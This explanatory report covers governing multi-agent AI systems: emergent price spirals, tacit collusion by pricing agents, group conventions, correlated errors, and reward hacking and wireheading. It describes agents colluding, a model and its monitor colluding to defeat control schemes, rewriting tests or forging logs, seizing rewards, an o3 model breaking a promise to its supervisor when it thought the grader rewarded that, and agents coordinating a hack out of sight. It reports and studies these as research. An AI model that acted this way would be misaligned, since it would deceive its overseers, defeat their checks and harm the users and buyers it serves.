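# Governing interactions among AI agents and keeping them understandable to people

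## Why a group of agents needs its own rules and its own explanations

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task over many steps, using a large language model to decide what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers' questions and process documents, and individuals use them to make bookings, buy things and write messages. Increasingly, these agents deal with other agents. For example, a supplier's agent may quote a price to a buyer's agent, or several copies of one coding agent may split a job between them. Governing these interactions means setting and enforcing rules for what agents may do to and with one another. Keeping the interactions understandable means making sure people can find out what a group of agents is doing and why. Both are harder for a group than for a single agent, even when every agent in the group works as its owner intended.

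### What an agent is

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, plans and reasons. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and passes the results back to the model. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not count as an agent here because it has no such loop. The harness can also include checkpoints where a person must approve an action, so an agent's freedom depends on its software as well as its model.

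Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works better for programming, where a computer can immediately check whether code works, than for legal advice, which a qualified lawyer has to judge. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, so if an agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test, it will learn to do that too, a problem known as reward hacking. When other agents are involved, an agent's score may also depend on what they do, and it can score as well by outwitting or accommodating them as by doing the task.

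### Where agents meet

A multi-agent system is any set of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. They may do so through a message, a shared file or a price on a public web page, even if nobody planned the connection. For example, two employees' assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system. Two copies of one agent also count as two agents, because each works from its own history and may act differently.

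*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three settings by how far the agents are under a common authority. In the simplest, one organisation owns all the agents. In the paper's example, on a new employee's first day, a personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent opens the accounts and a finance agent sets up the pay. On a shared platform, such as a marketplace, agents of different organisations interact under rules that all have accepted. On the open internet, an agent may deal with strangers' agents under no common rules. An owner has less control in each successive setting. A firm can halt every agent in its own pipeline, but on the open internet it can't halt the strangers' agents that its own agents deal with.

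By mid-2026, few of the marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that Reid and colleagues consulted were connecting agents on purpose, except in coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel. Most used agents internally, where staff could check the output, or gave them narrow customer-facing jobs. Consumers were less cautious, and their general-purpose agents, such as OpenClaw, were beginning to turn up as "users" of services that companies had built for people.

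### Two sensible rules and a $23 million book

Even simple agents can produce a bad result together. In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to price new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook of developmental biology. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, tracked the listings and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post kept in the AI Incident Database. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

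Each rule has a plausible commercial purpose. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and set its price high enough to cover buying the book elsewhere.

Together, the two rules multiply the price every day by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, the price doubles in roughly three days and rises from $100 to more than $23 million in under eight weeks. The listing peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's price.

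Either program would have passed a test on its own, because against a rival with a fixed price, each rule sets one reasonable price and keeps it. The failure comes from the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller chose. If the product is above 1, the price rises without limit, and if it is below 1, the price falls towards zero. Reid and colleagues make the general point in their 2025 report: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise, so safeguards on single agents can contain some group failures. But a seller has to think of the ceiling first, and nothing in its own rule suggests the need for one.

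### Kinds of failure and their causes

The most widely used classification of these failures is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. The paper sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* means that agents with the same goal fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Although each convention is sound by itself, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

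*Conflict* means that agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. War and overfishing are both examples. In simulations where language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

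*Collusion* means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete. For example, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Collusion also threatens AI safety, because many schemes for controlling a powerful model use a second model to monitor it, and these schemes fail if the two models work together.

Better models should make miscoordination rarer, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues don't expect better models to reduce conflict and collusion in the same way. In those cases, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

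Seven conditions, which Hammond and colleagues call risk factors, make the failures more likely. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows what others need to know and has reason to hide or distort it | A trading agent that sought profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole | After GPT-3.5 had rewritten news articles eight times, it could answer under 60% of factual questions about them, down from about 96% |
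| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of developers and users, favour agents with harmful habits | Over simulated generations, Claude agents kept cooperation at around 80–90%, while Gemini agents often fell below 60% |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | In the "flash crash" of 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another |
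| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make believable promises miss good bargains; those that can may also make believable threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system promised nuclear retaliation even if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds |
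| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes of attack | One doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

A failure usually combines an entry from each list. The booksellers' case was a small conflict, because they had different goals and reached a price at which neither could hope to sell. A feedback loop caused it. Hammond and colleagues stress that the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete.

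The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Emergent agency was the only factor without a case study, and in February 2025 the researchers knew of no instance of it among agents built on language models. That gap looks smaller since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. Several of the percentages above come from older models, so they show that a mechanism exists but may not reflect how often it operates today.

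### Three levels of understanding

People can try to understand agents at three levels. Inside a model, researchers study activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, for signs of what the model is about to do. For a single agent, they read the transcript, which records its inputs, messages, actions and, if the software keeps it, its written reasoning. For a group, they study how the agents interact, such as who influences whom, how far an error spreads, and which prices or customs come to prevail. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for the group level, including the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but does not test them in experiments.

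Each of the two bookselling programs was easy to understand because it only did one multiplication, and its records showed that it did this correctly every day. But nobody could explain the price without looking at both programs' rules together.

Language models allow a subtler version of this. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. The software paired agents at random, and each picked a name (a single letter) from a list of ten. Matching picks raised both agents' scores, and differing picks lowered them. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on one name, by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models.

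Some names won far more often than others, though all should have won equally often if the agents had no preferences. Yet two of the models showed no significant favourite in their first choices, before an agent had any memory. A simpler game with two names, M and Q, showed where the preference came from. The agents' choices stayed balanced through the second round and tilted from the third, because they reacted unequally to mirror-image experiences. After one mixed history, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same history with the names swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each success with the stronger name then made the next more likely.

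So in a sense the agents already had the preference, in the lopsided way they responded to certain histories. An investigator who tested one agent on every possible history, and knew how often each would occur, could have predicted which name would win. With five remembered rounds, there are 1,024 possible histories for two names and ten billion for ten. Which of them an agent actually experiences depends on whom it meets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents (2026)* states that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. The naming game supports the slightly weaker claim that prediction requires facts about the interaction that testing a lone agent does not ordinarily supply. A firm that owns every agent can gather those facts by running the whole group in a trial, but it cannot do so on the open internet, where it has no access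 to the other side's agents.

Even a complete and honest transcript of a deal cannot show a person what another agent would have got for them. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which Claude agents traded goods on behalf of 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with a weaker model as the agent and $65 with a stronger one. Employees with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

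### Why rules for single agents fall short

The usual way to control an agent is to limit it to actions authorised by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Baronchelli points out that this does not control the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains in a market of agents. Nobody authorised those, even if each bargain had its principal's authority. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not solve the problem either. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, can still bring about disastrous outcomes together, much as well-meaning people get drawn into conflicts that none of them wanted.

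Human organisations have long managed imperfect members, and Reid and colleagues think that much of their practice carries over to agents, such as narrow permissions, records for auditors, and a ban on one person both starting and approving a payment. Other practices assume that employees work at a pace a supervisor can follow, do not all make the same mistake at once, and fear dismissal. These assumptions do not hold for agents, which can spread an error before anyone reads the alert. A thousand copies of one agent share its flaws, and the threat of dismissal does not deter a copy that exists for an hour.

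People can also understand a group of agents without being able to control it, or be able to control it without understanding it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists legibility and interruptibility as separate principles for managing agents. Eisen understood the booksellers' price spiral well enough to forecast the next price to five significant digits, but he could do nothing about it. The sellers could have ended it in a minute, but they did not look for more than a week. Anyone answerable for a group of agents therefore has to consider both whether people can see what the group is doing and whether they can change it.

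## How competing agents come to coordinate without being told to

The two bookselling programs pushed their price so high that nobody would buy, and neither seller gained. Other pricing programs serve their owners better by settling on a price above the competitive level but low enough for most buyers to keep paying. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers reach that price without making an agreement or exchanging messages. It can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the sellers meet the same rivals repeatedly and react to what those rivals did last time.

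### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell the same product. In each round, both decide how many units to make, and the market price is 100 minus their combined output. Each unit costs 10 to make. If a firm expects its rival to make q units, its profit from making x units is (90 − q − x) × x, which is largest when x is half of 90 − q. Each firm's output is the best choice given the other's only if both make 30 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 900.

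A single owner of both firms would make 45 units in total, sell them at 55 each and earn 2,025. If the two firms each make half of that output, each earns 1,012.5, which is more than the 900 each earns when they compete. But each then has a reason to cheat, because the most profitable output against a rival that makes 22.5 units is 33.75.

| | Units made by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
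|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| Shared monopoly output | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 |
| One firm cheats | 33.75 and 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 and 759 |

Cheating is profitable in a single round, but over many rounds its profitability depends on how the rival responds. Suppose each firm threatens to return to 30 units for good if the other cheats. A cheater then gains about 126.6 in profit once (1,139 instead of 1,012.5) and loses 112.5 in every later round (900 instead of 1,012.5). The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Together, they are worth 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating is not profitable if this is at least 126.6, which requires δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

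A firm that uses software to set a new price every day and discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.9997, well above that threshold. Fast detection also helps, because if the rival needed two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheater would collect the gain twice and the threshold would rise to 0.73. On many online marketplaces, a program can look up a competitor's price at any moment.

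Buyers lose 787.5 a round. They pay 15 more for each of the 45 units they still buy, a total of 675, and lose another 112.5 of benefit from the 15 units the firms no longer make. The firms together gain only 225, so most of the buyers' loss benefits no one.

This arithmetic shows that a high price can last once both firms have reached it, but not that they will reach it, because competing forever is also stable for any value of δ. Two people could agree on the high price by phone. Experiments are needed to find out whether two programs can reach it without communicating.

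### Simple learning programs

The experiment that most later work builds on comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their simulated firms choose prices instead of quantities, but they face the same temptation to cheat. A method called Q-learning sets each firm's price. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates one cell:

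new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is a small number that sets how fast the program learns. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. It has no instruction to collude and cannot send messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 per cent (the competitive profit) to 100 per cent (the monopoly profit). Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent.

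High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained programs might miss chances to undercut each other. Economists usually also require a system of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old price, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it. When the researchers made future profits count for little (δ = 0.35), the programs' gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Both results fit the theory of the worked example, except that the programs' punishment was temporary. A permanent punishment would have kept their prices low, because each program sometimes cuts its price at random while it is learning.

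The weak point is how slowly the programs learn. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 19 months if they set one price a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still face a long period of random pricing that competitors could exploit.

### Agents built on language models

A language model doesn't need this training period because it is already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights that it could read in the next round. The instructions explicitly set the goal of maximising long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

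The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, either of which a manager could write without much thought. The "profit" version repeated the main goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability." The "undercutting" version encouraged riskier experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold."

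In this market a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the profit version they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked directly, agents with the profit version said all 20 times that a lower price sells more, so the undercutting version's remark about this gave its agents no knowledge that the others lacked.

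The agents' written plans are part of the explanation. Agents with the profit version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence prices, but these shifts are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

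Evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit version lowered its own price by only about one cent in the next round, and an agent with the undercutting version by about a fifth of a cent. When the two versions competed against each other, the undercutting agent earned more. Some of these high prices may therefore reflect a reluctance to compete rather than a credible threat of punishment. Buyers pay the same either way, but a determined competitor should be able to bring such prices down more easily.

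The researchers also tried making the agents less patient, because impatience destroys collusion in the worked example. They added a sentence to the undercutting version of the instructions saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The added sentence is true for any discount factor below 1, including 0.99, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the theory. But it does show how hard it is to predict the effect of a sentence in the instructions. Plans written under the new wording were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

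In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit version. The average price was 1.79, and average profit was about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same text, but it still kept the price above the competitive level.

A seller can't rely on an AI agent to say whether it will lead to collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not. The merchant and a competitor could both believe that in good faith. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it is hard to apply in such a case.

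### Whether it would happen in real markets

Most of these experiments have two similar sellers, and real markets are usually messier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of agents. Two patient language-model agents kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. Three kept them 36 per cent above it, though they took longer to reach that point. With four agents the figure was 11 per cent, and with five it was 3 per cent.

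In theory, the number of sellers matters less than it does in these results. In the worked example, going from two firms to five raises the required discount factor only from 0.53 to 0.64, which any frequently updated program still exceeds. Five sellers could therefore sustain a high price, but they seem to have trouble reaching one together in the first place. Q-learning programs handled additional competitors better. Calvano and colleagues found a gain of 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

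Differences between the sellers also make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were only about 10 per cent above the competitive level when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and 7 per cent when the agents had access to different data. Language-model agents facing Q-learning programs sustained no collusion, because the Q-learning programs did not respond to their price signals. New competitors make collusion harder too. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave the market at random, the gain dropped below 60 per cent and undercutting was often profitable.

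Sellers can collude in ways that a single price does not capture. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests enforced rules against collusion, starts from an earlier finding that firms run by language models and selling several products divided markets among themselves without communicating. It also cites work in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

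There is less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues support the worry about pricing algorithms with studies of German petrol stations and online retail, and with research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a good pricing program can raise markups without collusion, for instance by finding customers who will pay more. Airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI in pricing, so better evidence may come. For now, the experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high without being asked to, but not how often this happens in a market with many different sellers. The results on mixed groups suggest that it would happen less there.

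### Customs that a group adopts

Sellers in a market can coordinate only if they resist the temptation to undercut each other. Many other situations don't have this conflict. Agents that exchange files or schedule meetings mostly need to do the same thing as their partners, so they coordinate easily even in large groups.

More sellers make a high price harder to sustain, but in the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, more players did not stop a custom from forming. Groups of 200 agents agreed on a name after about as many rounds per agent as the groups of 24 described earlier, and groups that could choose from 26 names instead of ten also reached agreement.

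Once formed, a convention lasted until agents opposed it. To measure how much opposition was needed to overturn one, the researchers waited until a group had agreed on one of two names and then introduced agents that always used the other. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent is enough. For language models, the minority needed ranged from 2 per cent with one version of Llama 3 (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2.

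Much of the variation arises because groups favour some names over others. It takes many more committed agents to move a group away from the name it tends to choose than towards it. Groups built on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. An attacker may therefore need to control only one or two agents to change a custom, while an operator trying to correct a bad one may fail even with a majority.

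A trial with a small group, say 20 agents, may also mislead an operator who plans to deploy 2,000. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can strengthen individual agents' biases, reverse them or create new ones, and that the effect does not change in proportion to the size of the group.

### A thousand agents and no reward

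The naming game rewards agents for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent began with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current option, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, and their instructions did not tell them to agree.

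Most models leaned towards the majority, and one formula described nearly all of them. Let m be the lead of the first option, from −1 (nobody has it) to 1 (everybody has it). The chance that an agent picks the first option is

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 60 per cent of a group has the first option, so that m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks it with a chance of 55 per cent, and the lead shrinks. If β is 1, the chance is 60 per cent and the lead tends to stay put. If β is 2, the chance is 69 per cent, so the lead grows and feeds on itself. The same mathematics describes how the atoms in a magnet line up.

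Complete agreement takes a stronger pull. In a group that already agrees, each agent still has a chance of roughly e^(−2β) of departing from the majority. Among N agents, fewer than one will depart at a time, on average, if β is above half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study. More capable models generally had higher limits, and all of these models are now old, so group size may be little obstacle to agreement among current ones. That is an extrapolation, and the evidence for the largest groups is slight because the timing of GPT-4 Turbo's agreement at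 1,000 agents rests on a single run.

The researchers compare these numbers with the 150 to 300 people thought to be the limit for an informal human group. The comparison overstates what the agents did, because people in such groups keep up relationships and do things together, whereas these agents only read a list and picked a letter or a word. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the result shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

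Agents' tendency to follow the majority is enough to cause trouble by itself. Each agent that does so makes the majority larger, whether or not the majority is right. Someone who later sees a thousand agents agree may assume they made a thousand separate judgements, when most of them only followed the majority.

### When one agent is stronger than the other

All the groups so far contained agents of roughly equal ability. In a real market, some people will have better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of this in the employees' marketplace mentioned earlier. For a week in December 2025, the employees' agents, each with $100 to spend, posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without human intervention. In the run whose deals the employees then carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

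Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so an employee with the weaker model could not make up for it with better instructions.

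The fairness ratings did not reflect this gap, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. The survey also showed employees their results from all four runs without saying which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with gift money, so they may have cared less about a few dollars than a business would. A business that did care would need a way to measure its agent's performance, since it could not learn much from its impression of the deals.

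Once it had such a measure, it would presumably switch to the strongest model available, and so would its competitors. That would remove the imbalance, but it would also fill the market with copies of the same model, and collusion had been hardest to sustain in groups that mixed different models.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Similar agents can act in the same way at the same time even if they never interact or observe one another. If a thousand households' assistants use one model and read the same misleading report about an energy supplier, the assistants may all cancel the households' contracts on the same morning. Intercepting messages or changing customs among the agents would not prevent this, because their correlated behaviour has a common cause, such as the same model, similar training data or the same source of information.

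The main benefit of having many decision-makers is that their errors tend to cancel out, but correlated errors cancel less. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of N agents is then only as reliable as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents are only as reliable as about ten independent ones. Baronchelli makes the same point about markets, where millions of nominally independent participants can behave like a handful.

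Shared mistakes weaken checking in the same way. Suppose three agents review every payment, and each misses one faulty payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one faulty payment in a thousand gets past all three. If they are copies with the same blind spot, one in ten does, so the second and third reviews add expense without catching any more faulty payments.

Using models from different companies works as a remedy only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

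That finding is now disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the metaphors using several methods and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which would make any two metaphors about time look similar. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

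Neither study measures how often models make the same mistakes, which is what an operator most needs to know. How alike two models' writing is doesn't settle this, since they can describe time with the same image and still make different mistakes on an invoice, or write in quite different styles and miss the same fraud. An operator who wants independent reviewers would have to give the candidate models the same set of faulty cases and count how often they fail on the same ones.

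## Reward hijacking and wireheading when agents can share what they learn

Reviewers who share a blind spot miss the same fraud even if nobody is trying to exploit the blind spot. An agent trained by reward may learn to exploit it, because a grader's mistake can produce a high score just as good work can. When agents exchange messages or learn from the same pool of experience, one agent's discovery of such a mistake can lead the whole group to exploit it regularly.

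### The goal and the measure

Let w stand for everything that happens while an agent works, and U(w) for how good that outcome is by the standards of the people who set the task. Software can't compute U, so designers build a substitute. Some evidence about the outcome, e(w), reaches a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. The grader applies a rule g to the evidence, so the reward is

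R(w) = g(e(w))

Training pushes up the average R, which helps people only to the extent that outcomes with high R also have high U. Suppose designers want a program that sorts customers' addresses, and reward a coding agent for the share of ten tests that its program passes. There are three ways the agent can get the full reward without writing a program that does this.

- *Exploiting a flaw in the measure.* The agent writes a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints stored answers. The grader works exactly as designed, but the program fails on every other address.
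- *Interfering with the grading process (reward hijacking).* The agent rewrites the tests so that anything passes, which changes g, or forges the log that the grader reads, which changes e.
- *Wireheading.* The agent takes control of the stored score, holds it at the maximum and pursues that number instead of any outcome in the world. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire.

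Better tests can fix the flaw, and locking the test files can prevent the interference. A wireheading agent is harder to stop because it has a lasting reason to defeat the lock and to resist anyone who might lower its score. In a single run, though, such an agent may be hard to distinguish from one that edits a single test to finish a job.

Designers often make a measure flawed by rewarding a means to their goal as if it were the goal, a mistake that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. For example, a company might reward a support agent for closing customers' complaints, because closed complaints have usually been solved, and end up with an agent that closes complaints without solving them.

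*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical safety problems. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely hard-code answers to test cases, train on the test set and play down problems in their work. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one in which the model evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

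Models do not always learn to hack rewards, however. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples.

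### Would an agent want the reward itself?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would tend towards wireheading. They consider an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose people send it a high reward whenever the house is clean. They might want a clean house, or they might want the agent to receive high rewards, and both explanations predict the same rewards as long as people control them. The agent could test the explanations by sending itself a high reward while the house is dirty. Receiving that reward would fit the second explanation and count against the first. No observation can refute the second explanation, because the agent's only evidence about its goal is the rewards it has received.

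The argument holds only if the agent plans ahead, treats rewards as evidence about its goal, and thinks of the reward explanation. The agent must also not start out strongly favouring the explanation people intended, and it must be able to run the experiment without giving up much. Finally, it must be able to take control of the reward and keep that control when people try to intervene. The assumption about what the agent favours at the start is especially open to doubt. A person who holds a match to a thermometer does not conclude that the weather has changed, and an agent could likewise discount a reward that it had sent itself.

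A broader objection is that trained models may not resemble this idealised agent. Training uses reward to adjust a language model's network, but the model can learn to act in ways that earn reward without having any concept of it, let alone valuing it. People know that certain drugs would strongly stimulate their brains' reward system, but most don't want to take them.

### Evidence from models that track their graders

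Researchers can test whether trained models take their graders into account, but a model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what people want whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that such beliefs change its behaviour.

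The researchers taught models the grader's preference by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, since a capable model may suspect a test. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code while users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies then follow the grader, their code differs in a predictable direction, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking.

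Naming two parties with opposite wishes was essential. In preliminary experiments with only one named party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

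Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs and the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
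|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the documents that said the grader wanted honesty. After reading those, it kept its promise, but its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

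To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the grader's influence on coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

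These results weaken the objection that trained models ignore reward, but they don't establish what Cohen and colleagues predicted. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Also, breaking a promise in order to pass a test doesn't involve any control over the grader.

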